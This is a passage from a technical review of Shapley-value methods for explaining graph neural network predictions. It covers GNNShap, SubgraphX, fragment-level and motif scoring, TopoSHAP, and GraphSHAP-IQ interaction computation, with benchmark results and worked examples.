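| Coauthor-CS | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.189 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.059 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Facebook | 0.175 | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.130 | 0.061 |

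The choice of sampler hardly affects which edges rank highest, but it makes a large difference at the bottom of the ranking, where the GraphSVX-style sampler does worse than GraphSVX itself on four of the six graphs. This fits the earlier example of the five neighbours. An edge that seldom matters when it joins first or last may still matter when it joins in the middle, and a sampler that mostly skips the middle will rank it too low.

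GNNShap also beat the methods that don't use Shapley values. On Cora, the best of these methods, PGM-Explainer, reached a Fidelity+ of 0.133, while GNNExplainer reached 0.032. On Fidelity-, the closest of these methods was either PGM-Explainer or a simple gradient method, and its changes were about two to three times as large as GNNShap's.

Some of these comparisons were uneven. GraphSVX, PGM-Explainer and the gradient method score nodes, so Akkas and Azad gave each edge the average score of the nodes at its ends. An edge between two important papers then ranks high even if it carries no useful information. GraphSVX is at a further disadvantage because it never scores the target. If the missing score counts as zero, averaging halves the scores of the edges into the target, which all messages to it must cross. The test also deletes edges, as GNNShap does to build its coalitions, whereas GraphSVX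 isolates nodes.

Even so, GraphSVX scored slightly higher on PubMed, with a Fidelity+ of 0.138 against 0.136, using 1,000 samples. The gap is too small to rank the methods, but GraphSVX did about as well despite the averaging, so finding the ten most influential edges on PubMed didn't require a method that scores edges directly.

The differences in speed are much larger. For the 100 Cora nodes, GNNShap took 6.7 seconds with 10,000 samples, and GraphSVX took 908 seconds with 1,000. Most of that gap comes from the implementation, since the GraphSVX-style sampler took only 24 seconds within GNNShap's framework. GNNExplainer took 96 seconds and the gradient method took 0.35, so computing Shapley values is still much slower than the fastest alternatives.

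GNNShap loses its speed advantage over GNNExplainer when the neighbourhoods get very large. Akkas and Azad also tested a Reddit graph with 115 million edges, limiting the neighbourhoods so that each explanation involved about 7,200 edges on average. GNNShap took 178 seconds to explain 100 nodes and GNNExplainer took 102, but GNNShap's Fidelity+ was much better (0.061 against 0.003). GraphSVX did not finish a single run in five hours. DistShap, a later system, divides this kind of work among many GPUs.

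Akkas and Azad give no guarantee on the error of the scores. They rely on fidelity, which barely changed with more samples. On Cora, Fidelity+ was 0.206 with 10,000 samples, 0.204 with 25,000 and 0.206 with 50,000. This suggests the top ten edges were stable, but it is weak evidence about the size of any one score. For the author with 10,530 edges, 10,000 samples give fewer equations than unknowns. Many sets of scores would then fit the outputs equally well, and the fitting procedure would partly determine which set is returned.

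### Edges that count against a prediction

On Cora, deleting the edges with negative scores made the network more confident in its predictions. In *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025), Akkas and Azad used this to thin out a graph. They explained the prediction for every node, averaged each edge's scores over all the nodes whose predictions used it, and deleted the edges with the lowest averages without retraining the network.

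Using GNNShap's scores, Akkas and Azad could delete 80% of the edges in Cora and lose less than 2% in accuracy, with both a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network. Deleting edges by other methods' scores generally lowered accuracy more, although on CiteSeer all the methods did about equally well with the convolutional network. When Akkas and Azad replaced GNNShap's scores with their absolute values, accuracy fell significantly, because the thinned graph kept edges that worked against the predictions. This is good evidence that the scores' signs carry information. The fidelity tests couldn't have provided it, because they count a harmful edge as important.

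The deleted citations may not have been misleading. Akkas and Azad computed the scores for the classes that the network already predicted, including those of the test papers, so deleting the edges that oppose a prediction will tend to preserve it, right or wrong. They acknowledge that explanations of a poor model can mislead. The method also requires a lot of computation before it can save any. At the speed of the earlier test, explaining all 2,708 papers in Cora would take about three minutes, far longer than running the network once on the full graph.

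GraphSVX did less well in this test, and Akkas and Azad attribute this to averaging node scores into edge scores. They left out EdgeSHAPer because they regard it as a method for graph classification, although its protocol describes it as suitable for any GNN. Their experiments therefore don't show whether EdgeSHAPer or GNNShap gives better edge scores.

### GNNShap on particle jets

*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) applies GNNShap to whole-graph predictions from networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in proton collisions. The networks predict whether a jet came from a top quark, a Higgs boson or an ordinary quark or gluon. In the graphs used by one of these networks, LundNet, each edge connects a particle splitting to the earlier splitting that led to it, so edges have a physical meaning, much as bonds do in a molecular graph.

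For one of the other networks, Particle Transformer, deleting the edges that GNNShap selected destroyed the network's confidence in most Higgs and top jets, and keeping only those edges preserved it. For ordinary jets, deleting them made little difference. Patel and Ganguly's explanation is that a few energetic splittings identify a Higgs or top jet, whereas the evidence for an ordinary jet is spread over many weak ones. That is plausible, and it means Fidelity+ can be low even when every score is exact, because deleting a few edges changes little if the prediction depends slightly on all of them.

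On Particle Transformer, GNNShap concentrated its scores on the energetic splittings, while GNNExplainer and GradCAM, a gradient method, also gave weight to the low-energy particles around them. Patel and Ganguly attribute this to the Shapley axioms, which they say assign credit to the edges most causally responsible, but the axioms do not favour energetic splittings over weak ones. The comparison also mixes edge scores with node scores averaged over edges, as in the tests by Akkas and Azad.

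Patel and Ganguly also compared the scores with known physics by correlating them with standard measures of how many prongs a jet has. GNNShap gave the strongest correlation in the study, 0.65, for Higgs jets on Particle Transformer. But GNNExplainer's correlations were stronger than GNNShap's for Higgs jets on LundNet, where the edges have the clearest physical meaning.

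## Treating subgraphs, chemical fragments or rings as players

Scores for single atoms or bonds can be hard to use. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) point out in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* that chemists think in functional groups and ring systems. A map that ranks carbon atom 14 above carbon atom 12 therefore gives them little to act on. If a whole group of atoms is one player, its score refers to something a chemist could keep or replace.

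Using larger players can also greatly reduce the number of coalitions. The drug celecoxib has 26 non-hydrogen atoms, which gives about 67 million coalitions if each atom is a player. A standard set of cutting rules splits the molecule into four fragments, which gives 16 coalitions.

One could instead score the atoms and add up the scores within each fragment. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner tried this with scores that are not Shapley values. They varied whether they added the signed scores or their absolute values, and whether they divided by the number of atoms. Depending on these choices, the summed scores pointed to known active groups more or less often than a network trained directly on fragments. Shapley values are shares of one total, so it is natural to add them with their signs. But the sum generally differs from the score the fragment would get as a single player. In the a-b-c graph, b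 and c received 0.567 in total as separate players and 0.5 as a fragment.

### SubgraphX: searching for one important subgraph

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which looks for the connected subgraph, up to a chosen size, that matters most to a prediction. It doesn't need a list of groups in advance. There are usually too many connected subgraphs to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that mostly explores promising moves. Each move removes one node and its edges. If this disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece.

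Each round starts from the whole graph and removes nodes until the subgraph is small enough. At each step, SubgraphX considers up to 12 nodes, scores the subgraph that each removal would leave, and chooses the removal with the highest value of

Q + λ × R × √N / (1 + C).

R is the score of the subgraph left after the removal. Q is the average final score of the earlier rounds that made the same removal, C is the number of those rounds, and N is the number of rounds that have passed through this point. The constant λ, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10, controls how strongly the search favours removals it has rarely tried. After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the best of the small subgraphs that the rounds ended on.

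SubgraphX's score R for a candidate subgraph is an estimated Shapley value. The candidate is one player, and every other node within L steps of it is a separate player, where L is the number of layers in the network. SubgraphX draws 100 random coalitions of the other players, runs the network on each with and without the candidate, and averages the differences in output. Absent nodes keep their edges but have their features set to zero. The average estimates the Shapley value only if each coalition consists of the players that come before the candidate in a random ordering of all the players. If every coalition were equally likely, the average would instead estimate the Banzhaf value, a different rule for dividing credit.

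The scoring can also be used without the search. *Predicting Toxicity toward Nitrifiers by Attention-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* (2025) applies it to substructures selected using the network's attention weights. The other players are single atoms up to four bonds from the substructure.

Yuan and colleagues ignore nodes more than L steps away because a subgraph interacts mostly with its neighbourhood. This is an approximation, since two nodes up to 2L steps apart can interact by sending messages to a node halfway between them, and a readout can make any two nodes interact. SubgraphX also keeps the ignored nodes' features at zero in every run. In the one-layer a-b-c network, node a scores 0.8 when all three nodes are players and absent features are zero. SubgraphX would leave out c, which is two steps away, and a's score would fall to 0.3.

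### Results and running times

Yuan and colleagues compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer in six experiments on molecules, sentences and planted motifs. They also ran the same tree search with a simpler score, the network's output on the candidate subgraph alone. SubgraphX had the highest Fidelity+ in five experiments and came slightly behind PGExplainer in the sixth. The simpler search also scored below SubgraphX in those five, so the Shapley score seems to improve the search.

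The fidelity test set the features of the selected nodes to zero, which is also how SubgraphX represents absent nodes. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer select edges, which Yuan and colleagues had to convert into nodes. Both choices favour SubgraphX, though they may not account for a gap as large as the one on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain. These are the results for 50 of its molecules, with about 25 atoms each:

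| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, all other nodes as players | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

The search took more than ten hours when it evaluated every coalition instead of a sample. Yuan and colleagues attribute the 11-fold difference between the first two rows to the limit of L steps, but that limit doesn't reduce the computation in a single run of the network. The version with all nodes also used 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which would account for most of the difference by itself.

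Scoring takes most of the time. Each score takes 200 runs, so cutting a molecule from 25 atoms to 15 one atom at a time, with 12 candidates at each step, would take 24,000 runs in the first round. The choice of nodes the search considers also affects both the time and the Fidelity+. In a separate test, starting with the nodes that have the most neighbours took 21.5 seconds per molecule and gave a Fidelity+ of 0.61, while starting with those that have the fewest took 107 seconds and gave 0.66.

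These times have limited later comparisons. In *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), SubgraphX covered so few test graphs that its results were too variable to be reliable. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark, rates SubgraphX best, on average, of four methods that select edges. On the benchmark's synthetic graphs, SubgraphX had the highest overlap with the planted motif (0.271, against 0.135 for random edges). But it did worse than random edges on a measure of how much the prediction changes when only the explanation remains (0.548 against 0.419, where lower is better).

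### Each candidate has its own game

SubgraphX defines a new game for each candidate subgraph, in which the candidate's nodes form one player and the other nodes are separate players. The scores it compares therefore come from different games and are not shares of one total.

A user who runs SubgraphX and keeps the three best subgraphs can't read their scores as percentages of the prediction, because each score comes from a different game. In the a-b-c graph with absent nodes deleted, the candidate containing a and b scores 0.5 when c is the other player. In that game c also receives 0.5, so the total equals the prediction of 1. But when c is the candidate, a and b are separate players and c scores 0.433. The scores of these two candidates add up to 0.933, even though together they cover the whole graph without overlapping.

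The reason is that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the players involved, as *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) proves. The a-b-c game has two interactions, one of 0.6 between a and c and one of 0.4 that requires all three nodes. As separate players, b and c together receive half of the 0.6 and two thirds of the 0.4, or 0.567. As a single player, they receive half of each, or 0.5.

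The same arithmetic works for any group. If an interaction involves k members of the group and m outside players, the members receive k/(k + m) of it as separate players, but 1/(1 + m) as one player. Merging therefore reduces the group's share unless only one member or no outsider takes part. For an interaction among all six atoms of a ring and one outside atom, merging the ring reduces its share from six sevenths to half.

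SubgraphX also tends to overstate the score of the subgraph it selects, because it reports the highest of many noisy estimates. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been inflated by sampling error. Scoring the chosen subgraph again with fresh samples would remove this bias with little extra computation, since the search would not need to be repeated.

### Chemical fragments and exact values

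When chemical rules divide a molecule into groups of atoms, all the groups can be players in the same game. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* (Roth, 2026) cuts molecules with BRICS, a set of 16 rules for breaking bonds where a chemist might join two pieces in a synthesis. The fragments don't overlap, and a drug-like molecule usually has fewer than ten of them. Ten fragments have 1,024 coalitions, so the method can run the model on every coalition and apply the Shapley formula without sampling. For one dataset, Roth excluded the 13 molecules with more than 16 fragments.

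When the model is a GNN, the method deletes the atoms of absent fragments along with their bonds. The remaining atoms keep the features they had in the intact molecule, such as their numbers of neighbours and hydrogens, so the features of a carbon next to a cut still partly reflect the missing fragment. The method represents the empty coalition as a single artificial node with all features set to zero. For classification, the value function is the log-odds of the predicted probability.

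The values are exact in that they have no sampling error, but some of the pieces used to compute them are not molecules. Roth also warns that the values describe what the model has learned, not what causes a chemical property.

*Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* had earlier used chemical substructures without Shapley values. According to Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, it masks one substructure at a time and records the change in the prediction. This requires far fewer runs than computing Shapley values, but it counts joint effects more than once, as occlusion does.

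### The comparison on solubility

Roth trained a graph convolutional network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the measured solubility of 1,115 compounds. The random forest used a fingerprint of each molecule, which is a list of zeros and ones that records which small atomic environments the molecule contains. For both models, the fragment scores agreed with textbook chemistry. Carbon chains and aromatic rings lowered the predicted solubility, and polar groups such as amides raised it. A chain of four carbons had a more negative average score than a chain of three.

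Roth compared the fragment scores with atom-level SHAP on the random forest and with GNNExplainer on the graph network. In the examples, both of these methods gave quite different scores to atoms in the same functional group, and SHAP sometimes put most of the weight on a single atom, such as one chlorine. GNNExplainer's scores are unsigned, so they couldn't show whether a group raised or lowered solubility. Roth concludes that fragment scores are more coherent and easier to act on.

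The fragment map looks coherent partly because each fragment has only one score, so all its atoms must have the same colour. If the model depends mostly on the chlorine, the patchy map is more informative. The comparison uses example pictures and doesn't measure which scores are more accurate. It also doesn't include atom-level Shapley values for the GNN, so it can't show what larger players add to a Shapley explanation.

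Other results support the fragment scores more strongly. Roth took molecules that share a phenyl ring but differ in the attached groups, and for each molecule added up those groups' average scores over the dataset. The totals had a correlation of 0.87 with the graph network's predictions. A fragment's average score therefore helps predict its effect in other molecules, at least for solubility, where the models had learned a roughly additive rule.

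Roth also tested the effect of replacing fragments in a molecule that the graph network predicted to be mutagenic with a probability of 0.94. Roth separately replaced a fragment with a score of 5.8 and a phenyl group with a score of 0.6, using fragments whose average scores were negative. The network classified 92% of the new molecules as non-mutagenic after the high-scoring fragment was replaced, but still classified 81% as mutagenic when only the phenyl group changed. This test avoids running the network on disconnected pieces, and a chemist would want to know how such replacements affect the prediction. However, it covers only one molecule in this detail.

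In a third dataset, on compounds that block a coronavirus enzyme, a few closely related core structures had the highest scores, while the groups attached to them had little effect. Scores scattered across individual atoms could have hidden this pattern. Roth takes the pattern as a sign that the models recognise familiar families of compounds and may do poorly on new ones.

### Motifs supplied in advance

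*Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) presents GraphSHAP, which applies to graphs in which a given node always stands for the same thing, such as a brain region. The players are motifs, each a particular set of edges, which an expert supplies or GraphSHAP finds in a dataset beforehand. To mask a motif, GraphSHAP either removes its edges or toggles them, removing those that are present and adding those that are missing. Toggling lets a motif receive credit for being absent.

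Perotti and colleagues used ten motifs to explain a classifier that uses brain networks to distinguish people with autism from a control group, with an accuracy of 0.685. For one patient, the absence of a single motif received almost all the credit. With ten motifs, GraphSHAP can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. With 100, it uses only each motif's contributions when it joins a coalition first and when it joins last. When tested on the ten motifs, this shortcut produced scores that had a median correlation of 0.997 with the exact scores, which suggests that the motifs interacted very little.

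The largest score was about 0.02 for that patient but only 0.0004 for a second patient. Perotti and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the classifier was less confident about the second patient. But the scores divide up only the change in output from toggling all ten motifs. Small scores can also mean that the classifier relied on edges outside those motifs, so a user who supplies the wrong motifs will get small scores even if the classifier is confident.

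### TopoSHAP: atoms, bonds and rings in one game

SubgraphX and Roth's method combine atoms into larger players. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) instead keeps the individual atoms as players and adds larger units. It explains topological neural networks, which have a separate representation for each atom, bond and ring and pass messages among all of them.

TopoSHAP treats every atom, bond and ring as a player. To remove one, it sets the player's features to zero, cuts its connections and leaves it out of the readout. A ring can stay when one of its atoms is removed, losing only its connection to that atom. An average molecule in the benzene dataset has 21 atoms, 22 bonds and 2 rings, so the game has 45 players, compared with 21 if only atoms were players. TopoSHAP estimates their Shapley values from 128 orderings of the players, half of which are the reverse of the other half.

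TopoSHAP also returns a set of players chosen without Shapley values. It starts with all the players and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the model's output the least, until the set reaches the desired size.

Papillon and Miolane tested both outputs on four sets of GraphXAI molecules with ground-truth motifs. The measure is the number of atoms that the explanation and the motif share, divided by the number that appear in either. For each method, the table gives the better result from two types of network:

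| Method | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Alkane-carbonyl | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoSHAP, Shapley values | 0.859 | 0.507 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 3.3-4.0 |
| TopoSHAP, greedy removal | 0.969 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 0.354 | 0.33-0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.796 | 0.439 | 0.344 | 0.296 | 21-52 |
| PGExplainer | 0.642 | 0.555 | 0.290 | 0.205 | under 0.01, after training |
| GNNExplainer | 0.443 | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.80-0.82 |

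The abstract's "up to 112×" speedup is for greedy removal compared with SubgraphX. Computing the Shapley values was about 6 to 13 times faster than running SubgraphX.

Papillon and Miolane ran the tests in this table on ordinary graphs with only the atoms as players, so the accuracy and speed results don't measure how well rings work as players. The results count against larger players, because Shapley values for single atoms generally matched the motifs better than SubgraphX's search for whole subgraphs did. But with a graph convolutional network on the benzene data, SubgraphX scored 0.664 and the atom-level Shapley values only 0.467. The methods also remove atoms differently, which can change the scores a great deal. When Papillon and Miolane changed greedy removal to zero the features and leave the atoms in place, its best benzene result fell from 0.969 to 0.569 on the same type of network.

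### What happens when rings are players

With bonds and rings included, the overlap was mostly lower. For the Shapley values, it reached 0.459 on benzene and 0.257 on mutagenicity. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the networks differ and selecting a ring selects all its atoms, which can make the explanation larger than the motif.

Rings also cause a problem by duplicating information. In the usual setup, a ring's features are the sum of its atoms' features, and TopoSHAP leaves that sum unchanged when it removes an atom. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever it detects nitrogen, either from a nitrogen atom or from the ring's sum. If the atom and the ring are both players, either alone is enough to produce that output, so each scores 0.5. If removing the atom also updated the ring's sum, the atom would score 1 and the ring 0.

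When Papillon and Miolane gave every bond and ring the same constant features and retrained the networks, greedy removal improved on three of the four datasets, for example from 0.509 to 0.725 on benzene, but the effects on the Shapley values were mixed. When they kept the usual features and updated the sums after each removal, greedy removal improved only to 0.56 on benzene and got worse on the other three, so outdated sums are not the main reason for the difference.

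TopoSHAP did better than simpler methods on four datasets without known motifs. The test removes players in order, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. On protein graphs, TopoSHAP averaged 0.338, compared with 0.431 for a method that scores players by removing them one at a time (lower is better). As in the tests of SubgraphX, the test removes players in the same way as the explanation method.

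The separate scores for each kind of player can also help diagnose a model. Papillon and Miolane compared two networks that decide whether a surface made of triangles is orientable, as a torus is and a Klein bottle is not. On one such pair with equal numbers of nodes, edges and triangles, the weaker network relied on triangles but didn't distinguish those of the torus from those of the Klein bottle. The stronger network relied on nodes and edges, whose scores had opposite signs on the two surfaces. They suspected that the stronger network benefited from features describing the global shape. A version of the weaker network trained with such features reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the version they had explained, although the two versions also differed in other settings.

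### How much the partition decides

Methods that use fixed fragments or motifs choose the players before looking at the model, which may rely on different groups of atoms. Take four atoms in a row, w-x-y-z, and a network that outputs 1 only when x and y are both present. If the fragments are wx and yz, each scores 0.5, and a map of the molecule colours all four atoms equally. If the fragments are w, xy and z, the middle one scores 1 and the others 0. Both sets of scores are exact, but only the second identifies x and y as the atoms the network responds to.

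Zheng and colleagues conclude that this conflict is unavoidable, because no partition is universally accepted. They propose measures of whether a group makes a sound unit, which separate the interactions that contain the whole group from those that contain only part of it. In the example, the network's only interaction takes one atom from wx and one from yz, so neither fragment would look like a sound unit. Zheng and colleagues tested their measures on synthetic functions, text, images and the game of Go, but not on graphs.

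SubgraphX and the later method MAGE avoid a fixed partition by searching for subgraphs, but SubgraphX needs a separate game for every candidate. Another approach is to keep single atoms as players and add up their scores afterwards. The totals then stay consistent however one regroups the atoms, but computing exact values directly is infeasible for most molecules, and a total doesn't measure what the fragment contributes when it joins as a unit.

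Roth acknowledges that cutting the molecule differently could give different scores, but tested only the choice of baseline. Changing the random forest's output for an empty molecule from -1.06 to 0 barely changed the order of the fragment scores (correlation 0.98). Repeating the calculation with a second set of cutting rules would be just as easy. A molecule with eight fragments needs 256 runs, so a chemist could try several partitions with far fewer runs than the first round of a SubgraphX search, and check whether the same part of the molecule scores highest each time.

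## Scoring groups of nodes as well as single nodes

Whichever partition a chemist chooses, each part gets one number, which can't show whether the part acts alone or only together with others. Suppose two atoms, a and b, each have a Shapley value of 0.5. Three quite different networks could produce those scores:

| Atoms present | Effects add up | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
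| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model's output depends on two atoms, a and b, and is 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent. If each atom adds 0.5, removing a lowers the output to 0.5. If both atoms are needed, removing a lowers it to 0, and if either is enough, removing a changes nothing. Each atom's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases, but a chemist deciding which atom to replace would want to know which case applies. One remedy is to keep single atoms as players but also score groups of them.

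### Measuring what players do together

The discrete derivative distinguishes the three networks. For players i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, it is the change in value when both join T, minus the changes when each joins T alone:

Δ(ij, T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) - v(T ∪ {i}) - v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

With T empty, the interaction term is 0 if the two atoms' effects add up, 1 if both atoms are needed, and -1 if either is enough. A positive value means the players reinforce each other, and a negative one means they are partly redundant.

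The answer can depend on who else is present. In the a-b-c graph with absent nodes deleted, the discrete derivative for a and c is 0.6 without b and 1 with b. Möbius interactions remove this dependence by giving every group its own term. The term for a group S is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms of all the smaller groups inside S, including the empty one. Written out in full, it is

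m(S) = Σ (-1)^(|S| - |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every coalition T contained in S, including S itself and the empty coalition. For a-b-c, these terms are the two interactions from the fragment example: 0.6 for ac and, because the whole graph outputs 1, the remaining 0.4 for abc. All the other terms are zero.

Adding up the Möbius interactions of all the groups inside a coalition gives that coalition's value exactly, and no other set of scores does this. The interactions therefore contain the same information as the full table of values. Dividing each interaction equally among the nodes in its group gives the Shapley values: 0.6/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.433 for a and c, and 0.4/3 = 0.133 for b. The interactions can't be recovered from the Shapley values, because many sets of interactions give the same Shapley values.

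### Stopping at pairs or triples

A game with 30 players can have about a billion Möbius interactions, so an explanation usually stops at some maximum group size, called its order. In a game with n players, the scores are the Shapley values at order 1 and the Möbius interactions at order n. Scores of an order k between these are called Shapley interactions. There are several ways to compute them, which differ in how they distribute the effects of groups larger than k among groups of k or fewer players.

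An early index by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens averages the discrete derivative over the coalitions the pair could join. This gives (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 for a and c, and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the scores no longer add up to the prediction. In a-b-c, the three Shapley values and the three pair scores total 2.2, but the output is 1.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore the total by adjusting the scores of the smaller groups. At order 2, each player loses half of every pair score that it takes part in. They call the results n-Shapley values. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) takes a different approach. It keeps the Möbius interactions for groups smaller than k and divides each larger interaction equally among the groups of size k inside it. For a-b-c, the indices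 give these scores:

| Group | Möbius | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | n-Shapley, order 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | -0.067 | 0.433 |
| b | 0 | 0 | -0.067 | 0.133 |
| c | 0 | 0 | -0.067 | 0.433 |
| ab | 0 | 0.133 | 0.2 | |
| ac | 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.8 | |
| bc | 0 | 0.133 | 0.2 | |
| abc | 0.4 | | | |

Every column adds up to 1, apart from rounding, but the scores are easy to misread. The n-Shapley values are negative for all three nodes, although no node lowers the output by joining a coalition. Both order-2 indices give ab a positive score, although a and b do not raise the output without c, because a pair's score at order 2 can come entirely from larger groups.

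These indices apply to any model. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Shapley-Taylor index to graphs by building the graph's structure into the scores, as the Myerson value does for single nodes.

### Why most interactions in a GNN can be zero

Computing every Möbius interaction directly takes 2^n runs of the network for a graph with n nodes. Muschalik and colleagues prove that, for a common type of GNN, every interaction among nodes too far apart is zero. Their algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, uses this to compute the remaining interactions without sampling. It explains predictions about whole graphs and treats the nodes as players. It keeps absent nodes in the graph but replaces their features with the average over all the graph's nodes.

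The proof starts with the final representation of one node, i, which depends only on the features in its receptive field. If a group S includes a node j outside that field, the coalitions inside S can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they include j. Node i's representation is the same for both, but the Möbius formula gives them opposite signs, so their terms cancel and the interaction among S is zero for that representation.

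The next step requires a linear readout, meaning that the pooling is a sum or an average and the output layer only multiplies by weights and adds a constant. The output is then a weighted sum of the node representations plus a constant, so a group's interaction in the output is the same weighted sum of its interactions in the node representations. If the group doesn't fit inside any node's receptive field, those interactions are all zero, and so is its interaction in the output.

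Two distant atoms can still both have high Shapley values. The theorem only rules out a joint effect between them, so their separate effects add up. GraphSVX's shortcut of dropping nodes outside the target's receptive field doesn't work for whole-graph predictions, because the readout lets every node affect the prediction.

### A path of 20 nodes

Take a path of 20 nodes and a network with one layer. Each node's receptive field contains the node and its neighbours, so the largest fields are the 18 sets of three consecutive nodes. The coalitions that fit inside at least one field are:

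- the empty coalition
- 20 single nodes
- 19 pairs of adjacent nodes
- 18 pairs of nodes two steps apart
- 18 sets of three consecutive nodes

That makes 76 coalitions out of 1,048,576. GraphSHAP-IQ lists these coalitions and runs the network once on each. It then computes their Möbius interactions without further runs, because every smaller coalition inside a listed one is also on the list. Finally, it converts the interactions into Shapley values or into scores of any order the user wants.

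Each extra node on the path adds only four coalitions. Adding layers increases the number more because it widens the receptive fields. The count rises from 76 to 272 with two layers and reaches 960 with three.

At most three nodes have their own features in each of the 76 runs, so the network never runs on the intact path. The theorem still implies that the interactions add up to the network's prediction for the intact path, and one extra run can check this. If the total differs from the prediction, the network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

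A graph with n nodes needs at most n × 2^m runs, where m is the size of the largest receptive field. If no node has more than d neighbours and the network has L layers, m is at most 1 + d + d² + ... + d^L. This bound can be very loose. With up to four neighbours per node and two layers, m could be 21, and the bound for 30 nodes would be about 63 million runs. With a two-layer network, Muschalik and colleagues needed only 7,693 runs for the 30-atom molecule, compared with about a billion for direct computation.

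### Depth and density

Muschalik and colleagues calculated how much GraphSHAP-IQ reduces the number of runs on several datasets. These are their figures, to the nearest power of ten, for networks with one to three layers:

| Dataset | Average nodes | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^2 |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10^5 | 10^4 | 10^2 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10^5 | 10^3 | 10^2 |
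| BZR | 35.8 | 10^8 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10^6 |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but with three layers the method reduces the number of model runs needed by a factor of a hundred on PROTEINS and a million on COX2. The main reason is that the PROTEINS graphs, whose edges connect neighbouring parts of a folded protein, are about four times as dense as the small-molecule graphs in COX2. In a dense graph, a few steps from a node reach much of the graph, so the receptive fields are large. For graphs of the same kind, the number of runs grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs with one or two layers.

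Even after a hundredfold reduction, the computation may be too large. *TN-SHAP-G*, which presents a competing method, tests GraphSHAP-IQ on mutagenicity data. A molecule with 36 atoms, whose largest receptive field contained 13 of them, took 17,037 runs and 13 seconds. One with 47 atoms and a largest field of 17 took 286,782 runs and over 15 minutes. On PROTEINS, where some graphs have hundreds of nodes, GraphSHAP-IQ was feasible for fewer than 30% of the graphs.

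Between those two molecules, the number of runs rose 17-fold but the time rose 73-fold. Muschalik and colleagues had found that time was proportional to the number of runs, but they measured it on graphs that needed fewer than 10,000 runs. The arithmetic done after the runs is a likely cause of the difference. In their published pseudocode, the term for each group is a sum over every coalition inside that group. For a field of m nodes, that takes 3^m additions in total, or about 1.6 million for 13 nodes and 129 million for 17.

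### Comparison with sampling

When the receptive fields are too large, GraphSHAP-IQ can compute just the interactions up to a chosen group size. It then runs the network on each larger receptive field as a whole and assigns to that field the part of the output that the smaller interactions don't account for. A final correction to the largest field makes the scores add up to the prediction.

This can credit nodes for interactions they take no part in. Suppose nodes 5 and 6 on the path interact, no other nodes do, and GraphSHAP-IQ computes only single-node terms. The field of nodes 4, 5 and 6 and the field of nodes 5, 6 and 7 then each receive the whole interaction. Sharing it equally among the nodes in each field gives credit to nodes 4 and 7. The final correction fixes the total but not the individual scores.

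Muschalik and colleagues compared GraphSHAP-IQ with KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and other sampling methods on ten graphs of 30 to 40 nodes from each of three datasets. They gave each method about the same number of model runs and measured the average squared difference between its scores and the exact ones. The sampling methods still had errors of varying size when there were enough runs for GraphSHAP-IQ to be exact. With fewer runs, GraphSHAP-IQ was more accurate than the sampling methods when most interactions involved only a few nodes.

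The comparison required exact scores, so it used only graphs that GraphSHAP-IQ could solve exactly in at most 10,000 runs, or 32,768 for BZR. It therefore doesn't include the denser graphs that the approximate version is meant for. The approximate version's advantage could be smaller on those graphs, because larger receptive fields leave room for larger interactions.

The theorem can also improve the sampling methods. Muschalik and colleagues identified the interactions that must be zero and fixed them at that value before sampling, which made every interaction estimator except permutation sampling faster and much more accurate. This doesn't help with ordinary Shapley values, since every node belongs to at least one receptive field.

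### Benzene, pyridine and nitro groups

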